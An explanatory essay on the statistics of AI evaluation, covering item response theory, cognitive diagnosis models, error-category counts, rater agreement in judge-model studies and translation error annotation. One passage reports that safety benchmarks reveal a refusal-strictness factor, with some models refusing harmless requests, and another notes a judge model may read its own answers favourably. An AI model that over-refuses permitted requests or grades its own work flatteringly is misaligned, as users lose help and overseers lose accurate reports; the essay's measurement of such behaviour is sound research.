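Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject domains, and readers often take a model's domain subscores as evidence of separate abilities. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested whether the subscores reflect separate abilities. They used the 513 text-only multiple-choice questions and the 29 models that had returned usable answers to at least 95% of them. They excluded 85 questions that no model solved, because these could not distinguish between models, which left 428.

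Each question has a profile, which is the record of which of the 29 models got it right. If chemistry were an ability of its own, chemistry questions would tend to have similar profiles, because the same models would do well on them. Sharma and her co-authors reduced the profiles to the three directions along which they vary most (the first three principal components) and found that the domain labels explain 3.5% of the variation in those directions.

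A low percentage proves little by itself, because with only 29 models, even meaningless labels explain something. The researchers simulated datasets in which each model had a single ability and the domains made no difference. The domain labels still explained 3.1% on average, and more than 4.2% in one in twenty of the datasets. In the real data they explained 3.5%, which is below that cutoff and so is not evidence of separate domain abilities.

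This result is evidence against separate abilities only if the test would have detected them. Sharma and colleagues checked this by simulating models with two or three separate abilities, each covering a group of domains. The labels passed the cutoff in 97% of datasets when the abilities correlated at 0.7, in 79% at 0.8, and in 33% to 37% at 0.9. The test would therefore very probably have detected clearly distinct abilities, but it could easily have missed nearly identical ones. This limitation matters less because, by the rule of thumb from educational testing, domains correlated at 0.9 would rarely give useful subscores anyway.

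A more serious limit is that the simulated abilities were all divided by subject, so the test would miss an ability that spans subjects. Most failure modes do span subjects. For example, a model that overlooks negations will overlook them in both chemistry and philosophy. The result is therefore evidence against reading the subject breakdown as a profile of skills, but it doesn't show whether a breakdown by failure mode would be informative.

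Another test in the study also conflicts with the main result. The researchers compared the models' rankings between each pair of domains. The median rank correlation was 0.43, against an average of 0.68 in the single-ability simulations, and only 0.6% of those simulations gave a value that low. Even with four tests in the study, chance would produce a result this extreme in at least one of them only about one time in forty. Sharma and her co-authors conclude that the domains do not behave as separate abilities but that models' rankings do shift somewhat from one domain to another. They don't explain how both can be true. The analysis covers about a fifth of the benchmark, so results could differ for the questions with free-form answers.

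### Item response theory

The simulated models came from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that treats each response as a meeting between a test taker's ability and an item's properties. In the common two-parameter version:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the ability of the language model, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Discrimination determines how sharply that chance changes on either side. With a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a model one unit below it 27%. With a = 3, the figures are 95% and 5%. Nobody knows any of these values in advance, so software looks for the set of abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fits the whole table of right and wrong answers.

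The ability estimate, θ, can differ from accuracy even when there is only one ability. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theories of capability behind AI evaluations, points out that equally accurate models can have different values of θ, depending on how discriminating their missed items were. The two-parameter version weights each correct answer by the item's discrimination, a. A model that solves ten highly discriminating items and fails ten weakly discriminating ones therefore gets a higher estimate than a model that does the reverse. The estimate uses more of the information in the item-level data than a plain average does, but it is still a single number.

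Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each of them. With two abilities:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

Here d serves as the difficulty term. An item with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0 depends only on the first ability. When both discriminations are positive, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other.

In September 2026, the nonprofit research institute Ai2 used this approach to audit existing benchmarks. Its *BenchMIRT* uses the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten belong to a safety suite. The researchers did not give the software these categories, but it repeatedly found two main dimensions that matched them.

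BBQ is a benchmark that tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. One of its questions is about a grandfather and a grandson trying to book an Uber. A model can get it wrong because of prejudice about age or because it loses track of who did what. BBQ scores correlated at 0.85 with the general-reasoning dimension and at −0.06 with the safety dimension. So a low score may mean that a model misreads the questions, and those errors would count as bias in an overall safety average. Testers would call this a problem of construct validity. The correlation doesn't establish the cause of any particular wrong answer, but an evaluator can use it to decide which transcripts to read first.

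The signs of the correlations in the published table depend on the direction of each scale, which is arbitrary. HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, correlates with the safety dimension at −0.90, so that scale seems to run from safe to unsafe. The direction makes no difference for BBQ because its correlation is close to zero.

Ai2 also tested whether its method could predict a model's result on a question without using that model's answer to it. The method was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler method that assumes a model does about as well on each question as on the whole benchmark. The simpler method ignores how hard each question is, so some of the nine-point gain must come from accounting for difficulty, and would remain if Ai2's method measured only one ability. Ai2 concedes that the plain average is slightly better for ranking models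 by their performance on randomly held-out questions, so the average is enough for someone who only wants to know which model will get more questions right. All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear whether current models would show the same two dimensions.

A larger study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six benchmarks. It measured predictions by AUC, the chance that a correct response gets a higher predicted probability than a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. A single general ability reached an AUC of 0.90. Adding a specific ability for each benchmark raised it to 0.95, so the extra dimensions carry information that a single total would lose. Also allowing the specific abilities to correlate with one another lowered the AUC to 0.77, so a more detailed breakdown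 is not always better.

In safety testing, models that score well on one benchmark can tend to score badly on another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimated the abilities of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The first of the three is how strictly a model refuses. Models that do well on HarmBench, by refusing harmful requests, tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (the correlation is about −0.7). A model that refuses nearly everything and a model that refuses almost nothing could therefore have the same average across the two benchmarks, although users would quickly notice the difference.

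The other factors are harder to interpret. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the second one truthfulness, but it is based on two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The statistics indicate that scores on the two vary together, but the name is the researchers' interpretation. A different method for choosing the number of factors kept only two.

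### Which skills does an item need?

IRT abilities are matters of degree, and the analyst usually has to work out afterwards what they stand for. Cognitive diagnosis models start from a list of skills, each of which a test taker either has or lacks. A table called the Q-matrix records which item needs which skill. Here is a small one with the bakery question and two simpler items:

| Item | Understand "all but" | Subtract |
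|---|---|---|
| 1. A bakery baked 40 loaves and sold all but 12. How many did it sell? | 1 | 1 |
| 2. What is 40 − 12? | 0 | 1 |
| 3. A bakery had white, rye and oat loaves and sold all but the rye. Which did it keep? | 1 | 0 |

The best-known model of this kind, DINA, assumes that an item requires all of its skills at once. Let αₖ be 1 if a language model has skill k and 0 if it doesn't, and let qₖ be the item's entry for that skill. Then:

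η = α₁^q₁ × α₂^q₂ × …

P(correct) = c^η × g^(1 − η)

A skill that the item doesn't need has q = 0 and contributes a factor of 1. So η is 1 if the language model has every skill the item needs, and 0 otherwise. When η is 1, the model answers correctly with probability c, which is less than 1 because of slips. When η is 0, it can still answer correctly by guessing, with probability g.

Take c = 0.9 and g = 0.1 for all three items, and suppose a model gets item 1 wrong, item 2 right and item 3 wrong. The probability of this result depends on the model's skills:

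| Skills | Item 1 wrong | Item 2 right | Item 3 wrong | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Subtraction only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| "All but" only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.081 |

If the four combinations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this model can subtract but doesn't understand "all but" is 0.729 ÷ 0.828, or 88%. Three right-or-wrong marks are enough for a fairly confident diagnosis if the Q-matrix is correct.

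Now suppose every item in the benchmark is like item 1. The two columns of the Q-matrix are identical, and η = α₁ × α₂ throughout. A model that can only subtract, a model that only understands "all but", and a model with neither skill all have η = 0 on every item, so each has a 0.1 probability of answering any given item correctly. Statisticians say that the skills are not identifiable, because any set of results is equally likely under all three combinations. Adding more items of this kind would not help distinguish them.

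Evaluators can solve the problem by using items that need only one of the skills. They can also look at the answers themselves, not just whether they are right, because "12" points to the misreading and "38" to the slip in subtraction. Error attribution can therefore separate skills that no analysis of the scores could, at least when the different mistakes lead to different answers. Better items won't help if every language model has either both skills or neither.

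Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, applied DINA to 2,765 language models and 903 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Because experts would take a long time to write a Q-matrix by hand for so many problems, the researchers used a language model to turn each problem and its solution into a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. They then grouped similar problems into 28 clusters and treated each cluster as a skill. The software revised this first Q-matrix using the models' results, for example by adding a second skill to a problem.

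The paper cites a theorem under which this kind of method eventually recovers the right skills. Among other things, the theorem assumes that, for each skill, a certain share of items tests only that skill, which rules out the identical columns above. It also assumes that every combination of skills occurs among the models. With 28 skills there are 2²⁸ combinations, or about 268 million, and 2,765 models can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The method may work even when these assumptions fail, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will work on this dataset.

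Simulations are a better guide. In their harder simulations, with 30 skills, 1,000 items and frequent slips and guesses, Liu and colleagues classified 98% of individual skills correctly but got the complete skill profile right for only about 60% of the simulated models. Even these conditions were favourable in some ways, because half of the items tested a single skill and the simulated answers followed DINA.

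*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) combined a Q-matrix with multidimensional IRT to estimate how strong 41 models were in each of 35 abilities. A language model, supervised by experts, matched mathematics questions to the abilities. The estimates predicted performance on held-out questions from the same benchmark with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.89, depending on the model. Predictions from overall accuracy or from a single ability had an AUC of 0.50.

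That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because both of the simple methods assign the same probability to every unseen question for a given model, so they cannot rank the questions and must score 0.50. A method that used only the fact that some topics are hard for every model would beat them, even if all models had the same strengths. The comparison shows that the Q-matrix contains information about questions, but not that the 35 abilities add any information about a particular model beyond its total score. Ability estimates based on fewer than ten questions also tended to correlate weakly with accuracy on those questions, which matches the experience of educational testers.

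### Too few models

IRT was developed for tests with thousands of candidates and perhaps a hundred questions, whereas benchmarks usually have more questions than models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (July 2026), Jiang, Kwon and colleagues examined how this affects the estimates. They simulated results in 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks and compared four of the estimation tools that benchmark researchers use. The classical tools can become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The faster ones can produce unreliable rankings and item estimates when there are few models or when the models' abilities don't follow a bell curve. Abilities often form clusters instead, because many models are variants of a few originals.

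In the study of Humanity's Last Exam, software had to estimate two properties of each question from 29 right-or-wrong answers. If the strongest models all solve a question and the others all fail it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of the question's discrimination grows without limit. This pushed the estimates for 14% to 26% of the questions above the highest value the researchers allowed, depending on the random starting point. They sensibly responded by comparing their results with simulated data run through the same software.

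A simple way to detect the problem is to split the models into two halves and compute the estimates separately in each. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this for HarmBench, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other. Adding mild assumptions about which values are plausible raised this to 76%. Evaluators who want to label certain items as especially informative should at least run this check. Jiang and colleagues' warning does not apply to Haberman's criterion, which requires no estimates for individual items, but the reliabilities and correlations it uses are also imprecise when only a few models took the test.

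### Fifty errors in seventeen categories

As models improve, they make fewer errors to divide among the categories, and testing more models would not solve this problem. A model with 95% accuracy on 1,000 items makes 50 errors, an average of about three for each of ErrorAtlas's 17 categories.

The total is fairly precise. If a model gets 50 of 1,000 items wrong, and the items are a random sample of the questions that matter, the overall error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7% to 6.5%. A category with three of those errors has a rate of 0.3%, with an interval from 0.06% to 0.87%, so the upper end is about 14 times the lower. That category's share of all errors is 6%, with an interval from about 1% to 17%. Mistaken labels would add uncertainty that these intervals don't include.

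Small error counts also make comparisons between models unreliable. Suppose one model makes three misreadings on the 1,000 items and another makes eight, on different items. If both were equally prone to misreading, a gap at least this wide would still occur about 23% of the time. The second model would need 12 misreadings for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

A chart of the 17 categories would also show peaks and gaps that are due to chance. If each of the 50 errors were equally likely to fall into any category, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one category stayed empty, and more than a one-in-three chance that some category had seven or more errors. A reader would naturally mistake the tallest bar for the model's main weakness.

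By Haberman's criterion, such counts can add little. Suppose a group of strong models averages three misreadings each, and their true misreading counts (what each would average over many equivalent benchmarks) have a standard deviation of 1, so that most lie between two and four. The true variance is 1, and luck adds a variance of about 3, because the variance of a small random count is roughly equal to its average. The reliability is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25. Suppose also that the models' true totals average 50 errors with a standard deviation of 12. The total then has a true variance of 144 and a luck variance of about 48, so its reliability is 0.75. If true misreadings correlate with the true total at 0.7, the PRMSE of the total is 0.7² × 0.75 = 0.37. Because this is higher than 0.25, the total number of errors would be a better guide to how often one of these models misreads than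 a count of its misreadings.

Estimating a category's rate to within about a quarter of its value takes roughly 60 errors of that kind, or about 20,000 items at three errors per 1,000. Merging the 17 categories into three takes less work and would leave about 17 errors in each, with an interval from roughly 10 to 27. An evaluator can also pick harder items, which produce more errors, but the breakdown would describe only how the model fails on those items, and the model may fail differently on easier ones.

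## Do raters agree on why an answer is wrong?

An error label is informative about a model only if another careful rater would choose the same one. The annotators of AttriData, the dataset of labelled chatbot answers, agreed well on their categories. Other projects have found far less agreement. In November 2026, Beesetty published a detailed investigation of how raters in one of these projects came to disagree.

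Beesetty wanted to measure how often models identify part of a problem and then fail to use it, which the paper calls Compositional Collapse. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour for the first 40 hours of a week and $30 an hour after that, and a model is asked for the pay for 45 hours. The model shows Compositional Collapse if it writes that the rate rises after 40 hours but then multiplies all 45 hours by $20. A model that never mentions the higher rate has made a different mistake, and so has one that sets up the calculation correctly but adds $800 and $150 wrongly.

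Twelve models attempted 22 grade-school word problems, in batches that together covered eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5 received each response with the question and the reference answer, judged whether the answer was correct, and quoted any evidence of Compositional Collapse or of two other failure modes. This produced 2,316 usable records, including 1,546 wrong answers. Collapse was the most common label for all twelve models.

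Beesetty then asked native speakers of all eleven languages to check 179 of the responses. They decided whether each answer was correct and, if it wasn't, whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They weren't shown the category's name or the judge's verdicts.

### Cohen's kappa

The native speakers considered 142 of the answers wrong. Their labels and the judge's compare as follows:

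| | Human: Collapse | Human: not Collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: not Collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The judge and the humans agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 of the 142 answers, or 50.7%, but they would have agreed on some answers by chance. The judge chose Collapse for 94 answers and the humans chose it for 52. If their choices were independent, both would choose Collapse for (94 ÷ 142) × (52 ÷ 142) = 24.2% of answers, and both would reject it for (48 ÷ 142) × (90 ÷ 142) = 21.4%. The agreement expected by chance is the sum, 45.7%.

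Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters get from chance towards perfect agreement. With pₒ as the observed agreement and pₑ as the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ) = (0.5070 − 0.4567) ÷ (1 − 0.4567) = 0.093

On why an answer was wrong, agreement between the judge and the native speakers was less than a tenth of the way from chance to perfect. On whether the answers were correct, their kappa was 0.932, and all four of their disagreements involved responses that had been cut short. The native speakers could evidently read the responses and understood the problems.

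High raw agreement can also be misleading. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people checked failed runs of AI agents against a list of 17 error codes and agreed on 86.8% of their decisions, but their kappa was only 0.472. Most codes don't apply to most runs, so two people who usually answer "no" will often agree even if they disagree on the difficult cases. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement.

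### When two labels fit

Another failure mode on Beesetty's list is Reasoning Drift, in which the early steps are correct and a later step introduces an error that carries through to the answer. The pay calculation fits this description too, because the first step, that the rate rises, is correct and the error comes later, in the multiplication.

Of the 1,546 wrong answers, 775 (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, and 761 of these had evidence for Collapse and Drift only. To give each answer a single label, Beesetty's program tested the categories in a fixed order, which happened to start with Collapse, and stopped at the first match.

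When Beesetty moved Drift to the front of the order, it became the most common failure mode in eleven of the twelve models. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Collapse accounted for 50.0% of errors under the original order, and Drift accounted for 77.4% under the new one. Across all six possible orders, Collapse's share of all errors ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, even though the responses and the judge's evidence stayed the same.

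Both ends of that range are meaningful. About 26% of the errors fit Collapse and nothing else, while about 76% fit Collapse at all. An evaluator can publish both numbers, whereas a pie chart has room for only one number per category, and readers can't tell that it depends on the order of the tests. (ErrorMap's rule of labelling the first major error is a less arbitrary way to break ties, but it still hides the overlap.)

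The overlap also varied between models. Only 10.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's errors fit several categories, compared with 72.3% of those by Neural-Chat-7B, the weakest model. Comparing a strong model with a weak one would therefore mix real differences in behaviour with differences in how much the tie-break affects the results. Sonnet 5 was judging its own responses, so its low figure could reflect clearer mistakes or a favourable reading of them.

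### The category, the model or the instructions

A kappa of 0.093 could mean Compositional Collapse is too vague for anyone to apply consistently. To find out, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language rate the same 142 answers without seeing the earlier labels. This reviewer marked 21 answers as unclear. On the other 121, the two humans agreed at a kappa of 0.659, so the category was usable. If we count every "unclear" as Collapse, their kappa is still 0.467.

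The judge model was the next possible cause. Beesetty reran Claude Sonnet 5 on the same answers, this time with the human reviewers' exact instructions. It gave a definite label to 106 of the 121 answers.

| Raters | Answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First human and second human | 121 | 0.659 |
| First human and judge with original instructions | 121 | 0.074 |
| Second human and judge with original instructions | 121 | 0.094 |
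| First human and judge with human instructions | 106 | 0.537 |
| Second human and judge with human instructions | 106 | 0.636 |
| Judge with original and judge with human instructions | 106 | 0.197 |

When given the human instructions, Sonnet 5 agreed with the second reviewer almost as well as the two humans agreed with each other, but it barely agreed with its own earlier labels. The model could therefore draw the distinction that people drew, and the original instructions had led it to draw a different one. Beesetty concludes that the problem lay mainly in the prompt and response format the judge used to apply the category.

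The two sets of instructions differed in four ways. Under the original prompt, parts of a problem counted if the model had "noticed or invented" them, while under the human version they counted only if the model had noticed them. The judge had to search every response for each failure mode, which may encourage it to find something, whereas people answered one yes-or-no question about answers they had already judged wrong. Only the humans received a worked example. The original prompt also required the judge to inspect the response against the reference answer. Because Beesetty changed all four at once, the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

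It also doesn't show that the original labels were wrong by the original, broader definition. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. The paper first tests whether a judge's ratings stay stable when the prompt gains a typo, a line break or a synonym, and only then whether they match human ratings. A judge could pass the stability test but consistently measure something other than what people mean by a category.

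A second judge model would not have revealed the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the original prompt, agreed with Sonnet 5 at 0.333 but with the two humans at only 0.064 and 0.090. Models given the same instructions can depart from human judgement in the same direction. The humans' agreement may also partly reflect shared instructions, since they had all read the same example of a quantity computed and then left out of the final step. Their agreement shows that people given this definition and example can reproduce each other's labels, but it doesn't prove that the labels identify what went wrong inside the model.

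Even when people agree well with each other, a judge model may not apply their categories reliably. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied models compressed to save memory. Two people labelled responses with a kappa of 0.906. The researchers then used a judge model to label 30,000 responses and ran a second judge on a sample of 600. The two judges agreed on 80.6% of cases of "Shortcut Collapse", which is easy to see from the structure of a response, but on only 7.7% of cases of "Overcounting", where a model keeps calculating after it has reached the right answer. They agreed on no cases of "Confidence Snowballing", where an early error spreads unnoticed. The researchers mark the last two categories as less reliable throughout their results.

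### Thirteen puppies with spots

With its original instructions, the judge had labelled 66.2% of the 142 answers as Collapse, compared with 36.6% for the first native speakers. Beesetty looked for the answers that produced this gap rather than reporting it as a bias of judge models.

Much of the excess came from one round of testing with two problems. In that round, the judge assigned Collapse 4.18 times as often as the humans did, compared with 1.17 times elsewhere. In the English text, the dogs of a man called Ibrahim each have "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots.

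Ibrahim's dogs have 702 of the problem's 900 puppies, and 99 of the other puppies have spots. In the English text, all of Ibrahim's puppies are spotted too, so the reference answer is (702 + 99) ÷ 900 = 89%. A reader of the Bengali or Chinese text has no reason to count Ibrahim's puppies as spotted and gets 99 ÷ 900 = 11%. None of the twelve models gave the reference answer in either language.

The models that answered 11% had correctly solved the problem they were given, which contained a translation error. A judge that has the reference answer can mistake this error for a reasoning failure, Collapse, because the model mentions Ibrahim's 702 puppies, includes them in the total, and then seems to forget them when counting spots. The judge assigned that label to 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese responses, while the first human reviewers assigned it to 4 and the second to 8. One Chinese reviewer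 remarked, without being asked, that the model had treated the puppies as unspotted "because spots were not mentioned".

Beesetty also found other defects by comparing the numbers in each problem across the translations. For example, one Chinese item says that every apartment in five complexes is vacant, instead of eight in each, which changes the answer from 40 to 500. But this check can't find the missing spots, because the number 13 is still there. Finding such errors requires someone to read the text. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), professional translators did this systematically, marking every error in a sample of translated test items. However, each language had only one translator, so the paper can't show whether translators would agree on the errors.

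The missing clause explains many of the judge's excess Collapse labels, but not the low agreement. Without that round, the judge and the humans used the label at similar rates (56.5% and 48.2%), but their kappa was still only 0.180 because they often applied it to different answers. Similar totals are poor evidence that two raters agree. Beesetty points out that raters who disagree about individual answers might still rank models in the same order. Testing that would require many more human labels per model.

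### Limits and recommended checks

The study covers only eight distinct problem structures, since many of the 22 problems are the same text with different numbers. All are school maths, and the results concern one judge prompt and one category, which Beesetty defined. Each language had a single reviewer per round, so an unusually strict reviewer would look like a difference between languages. Beesetty also reviewed the Telugu responses in the first round. Beesetty hypothesizes that other taxonomies have similar problems.

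The paper recommends four checks before anyone compares failure-mode rates between models:

1. Change the order in which the program tests the categories. If the most common category changes, report how many errors fit each category at all.
2. Report how many errors fit more than one category.
3. Have people label a sample that includes the difficult cases.
4. If the judge uses a label much more or less often than people do, find the items responsible before reporting the gap.

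The first two use labels that the evaluator already has. The third is easy to do badly. When reviews for only six of the languages had come back, the judge and the humans seemed to use the Collapse label about equally often (62.1% and 58.6%). Those six happened to be the languages in which the models performed best, and they did not yet include the defective Bengali translation.

### Reporting every failed requirement

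An evaluator can avoid tie-breaks by recording every cause of an error instead of choosing one. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on decisions governed by written rules, such as whether a contract implies a certain obligation or whether a basketball transaction is allowed. The model must justify its decision, and the benchmark records every requirement the justification fails to meet.

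GPT-5.6 Sol first extracts what the response states about the rules, the conditions of the case, the evidence and how these combine into a decision. It is not given the reference answer or the list of required grounds. A program then compares the extracted statements with that list. This separation makes it harder for the language model to report a failure that is not in the response, as Beesetty's judge did when it was given the reference answer.

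The benchmark also assesses the justifications for correct answers. In one example, two responses rightly reject a claim. One relies on a missed deadline, although a valid waiver had removed the deadline. The other acknowledges the waiver and rejects the claim for lack of coverage. Both responses receive the same accuracy score. An average of 40.2% of correct answers across six models had an incomplete justification, with a range from 24.8% to 76.7%.

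The table below shows how often these justifications failed each of the four requirements. In the last column, each response counts as one error split equally among the requirements it failed, so a response that failed two adds half an error to each.

| Requirement | Responses that failed it | Responses that failed only this one | Share after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the right rules | 44.5% | 31.8% | 36.4% |
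| Judge every condition correctly | 32.3% | 2.8% | 15.2% |
| Support judgements with evidence | 33.9% | 20.0% | 25.2% |
| Combine the judgements properly | 41.6% | 9.5% | 23.2% |

A program that assigned each failure to the first error type it matched would attribute 32.3% of these failures to wrong or missing conditions if it checked conditions first, and 2.8% if it checked them last. Dividing each response equally among the error types it matches avoids choosing an order, but equal division is also a convention. Zhao and colleagues therefore say that their breakdown identifies weaknesses but does not isolate their causes.

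A model that gives one decisive reason and stops can be right and still count as incomplete, because the list of required grounds is stricter than logically necessary. The 40.2% figure is therefore not the rate of faulty reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues told the models to cover every ground, the average rate of incomplete justifications fell by only about two percentage points with free-form answers and about one with structured ones.

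Three legal experts reviewed 720 responses, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label 87.1% of the time (kappa 0.739). That agreement is much better than with Beesetty's original judge, but the question was also easier, because the experts had the list of required grounds and the comparison covered only whether a justification was complete, not which requirement it had failed.

Having the list seems to matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues also asked judge models and other automatic scorers to identify, without the list, which correct answers had incomplete justifications. The best of the eighteen scorers reached an AUC of 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.55, although experts had mostly accepted the labels based on the statements it extracted.

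### Detecting a mistake and naming it

In *MisconceptDialogue*, a study of language models as maths tutors, the model that was best at detecting pupils' mistakes was the worst at naming the misconceptions behind them. The researchers measured detection with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a model finds most of the real mistakes and raises few false alarms.

Detection scores can mislead. When the researchers showed the models more of the conversation, the models became more likely to call a response wrong, and the rate rose from 55.8% to 79.7%. As a result, all five seemed to get better at detecting mistakes on two datasets in which every pupil response was wrong, but they got worse on a dataset that mixed right and wrong responses. Error attribution usually starts from a set of wrong answers, so it also rewards a judge that finds fault with everything.

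Raters can also disagree about whether an answer is correct. After the tutoring, three people judged whether simulated pupils had understood the material, and their average kappa was 0.51 on clear dialogues and 0.55 on borderline ones. An exact-match program counted 42.1% of 2,250 tutoring sessions as successful, while a judge model that also gave credit for sound reasoning counted 81.3%. Beesetty's raters agreed almost perfectly on correctness because each answer was a number they could compare with another number.

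In this experiment, the pupils' progress could not be used to tell which diagnosis was right, even though a tutor who knows the real misconception should teach better. Tutors succeeded 76.6% of the time with the correct diagnosis and 80.8% with a deliberately wrong one of the same general type, a difference that was not statistically significant. The pupils were language models, and may have recovered under any reasonable tutoring.

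Vague definitions are a more ordinary source of disagreement. For *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, human raters agreed well on the scores but reached a kappa of only 0.31 when choosing among 13 error types, or 0.41 with partial credit for similar labels. The researchers blame their guideline, which didn't clearly distinguish a hallucinated answer from a wrong answer of the right kind. They use the error types only for description.

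### Marking errors in translations

Translation researchers have worked with error categories for longer than most evaluators of language models. Their standard scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), dates from 2014. An expert marks the stretch of text that contains an error, chooses a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and grades the error as major or minor. The score typically counts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for punctuation, so anyone with the expert's marks can trace it to particular words.

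But different experts produce rather different marks. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compares three independent rounds of human MQM annotation of the same German and English translations. The table gives the average F1 between two human rounds and the range of F1 for four judge models compared with the humans.

| What has to match | Two humans | Judge model and human |
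|---|---|---|
| Location of the error, with at least one character in common | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Location and the category "mistranslation" | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Location and the category "omission" | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Location and the category "grammar" | 0.18 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Location and the category "inappropriate for context" | 0.07 | 0.05–0.06 |

Much of the disagreement arises before the experts choose a category, because they don't mark the same places. They are working with long passages in which any phrase might be wrong, whereas the raters in Beesetty's study already knew that the answer was wrong. F1 also doesn't correct for chance agreement, so these figures can't be compared with kappas. But agreement is clearly lowest for rare categories, which are also the ones for which a total score is least informative.

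Raters disagree partly because they overlook errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed completed annotations without being told whose they were. They kept 81% to 83% of their own marks unchanged, but only 62% to 67% of a colleague's. They also marked errors they had missed the first time, equal to 30% to 41% of the number they had originally marked. After this second pass, separate groups of annotators agreed more with each other.

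Riley and colleagues measured how often reviewers accept someone else's wrong labels by planting false error labels at random places. The reviewers left 13% of them untouched in Chinese–English translations and 25% in English–German ones, and one reviewer accepted 79%. Asking a rater to approve an existing label therefore tends to overstate agreement. A blind second rating, like the one Beesetty commissioned, avoids this problem.

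How thoroughly people search for errors also depends on the procedure. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) introduces a procedure called RATE and compares it with annotations from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. RATE annotators found 90% of the errors that WMT annotators had marked, but WMT annotators had marked only 21% of the errors that RATE annotators found. If one system's errors were counted by WMT annotators and another's by RATE annotators, the difference between the counts would mostly reflect the procedures.

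Broad categories make agreement easier but less informative. In *LQM*, Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026) applied MQM to translations between English and seven Arabic dialects, and annotators labelled 60% of the 6,113 errors "mistranslation". They used the label for anything that fit nowhere else, from mangled proverbs to the wrong form of address, so two raters could agree on it while having different problems in mind. Magdy and colleagues replaced it with more specific categories. The largest covers 14.8% of the errors and applies when a model writes in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language, instead of the dialect the task calls for.

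Better instructions don't always get a judge model to penalize that mistake. Almaghout and colleagues also examined translations into Egyptian Arabic, about 60% of which were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Both the human annotators and the judge models were explicitly told to give zero points to a translation in the wrong language or variety. The annotators did so, and Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was above 0.90 for their scores. The judge models still gave these translations high scores because the meaning was accurate, and their agreement with the humans was worse than chance.

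Some evaluators have stopped asking annotators for error categories. In Error Span Annotation, a cheaper successor to MQM, annotators mark only the location and severity of each error and enter the overall score directly. WMT used it for its 2026 human evaluation. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the published data contain 561,481 marked errors, 49.1% of them major, and the category field is empty for every one.

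## How can the way a task is built lead to the wrong diagnosis?

Raters can agree on a label and still be wrong about the model, because the mistake may lie in the task, as when the translation left out the puppies' spots. Before concluding that a model loses negations, an evaluator has to rule out a faulty item, a scoring program that rejected a good answer, ambiguous wording, and the possibility that the questions with negations are harder for other reasons.

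Psychological testers discuss such problems as questions of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. Its team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they tested, though nearly half of those definitions are contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a statistic related to kappa averaged 0.52).

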